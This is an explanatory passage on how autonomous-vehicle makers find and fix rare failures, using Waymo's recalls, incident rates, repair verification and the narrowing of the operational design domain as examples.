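Some failures will still reach the road, and the manufacturer has to notice them quickly. Waymo found the school-bus event of September 2025 through field monitoring. Monitoring is effective with a large fleet because rare failures appear sooner. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November 2026, three more on 9 November, and a recall of 4,488 vehicles. The fleet therefore had an incident about every four days. If all 4,488 vehicles were in service every day, that is about one incident per 16,000 vehicle-days, or one every 45 years for a single car.

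The same numbers can be used to estimate how quickly a fleet can check a repair. If incidents were independent, about 49,000 vehicle-days without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, which would take the whole fleet 11 days. For a failure a thousand times rarer, the check would take 30 years. But three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, so the incidents were not independent, and the real check takes longer and has to include enough closures.

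Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened in traffic, and the repair may not work. All of Waymo's freeway-capable cars had received the software fix for construction zones by 29 June, months before the autumn incidents. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations involving stopped school buses also came after the company said it had deployed a fix. One possible reason is that a repair, like a test, can fit the reported events too closely.

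Overall crash statistics do not reveal this kind of problem. Waymo says that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That could be true even if the cars handle one rare situation badly, because that situation contributes so little to the total. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the software and vehicles also keep changing, so a different system may have driven the older miles.

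When a repair is not ready, a manufacturer can shrink the ODD. According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim remedy for flooded lanes was to tighten the weather limits on its service and update its maps. For closed freeway lanes, it stopped driverless freeway rides. Shrinking the ODD works immediately, but it makes the car less useful and depends on the car or its operators recognising the excluded condition in time. Excluding freeways also removes every freeway combination from the denominator, so the suite's coverage of the ODD can rise even though the car drives in fewer conditions.
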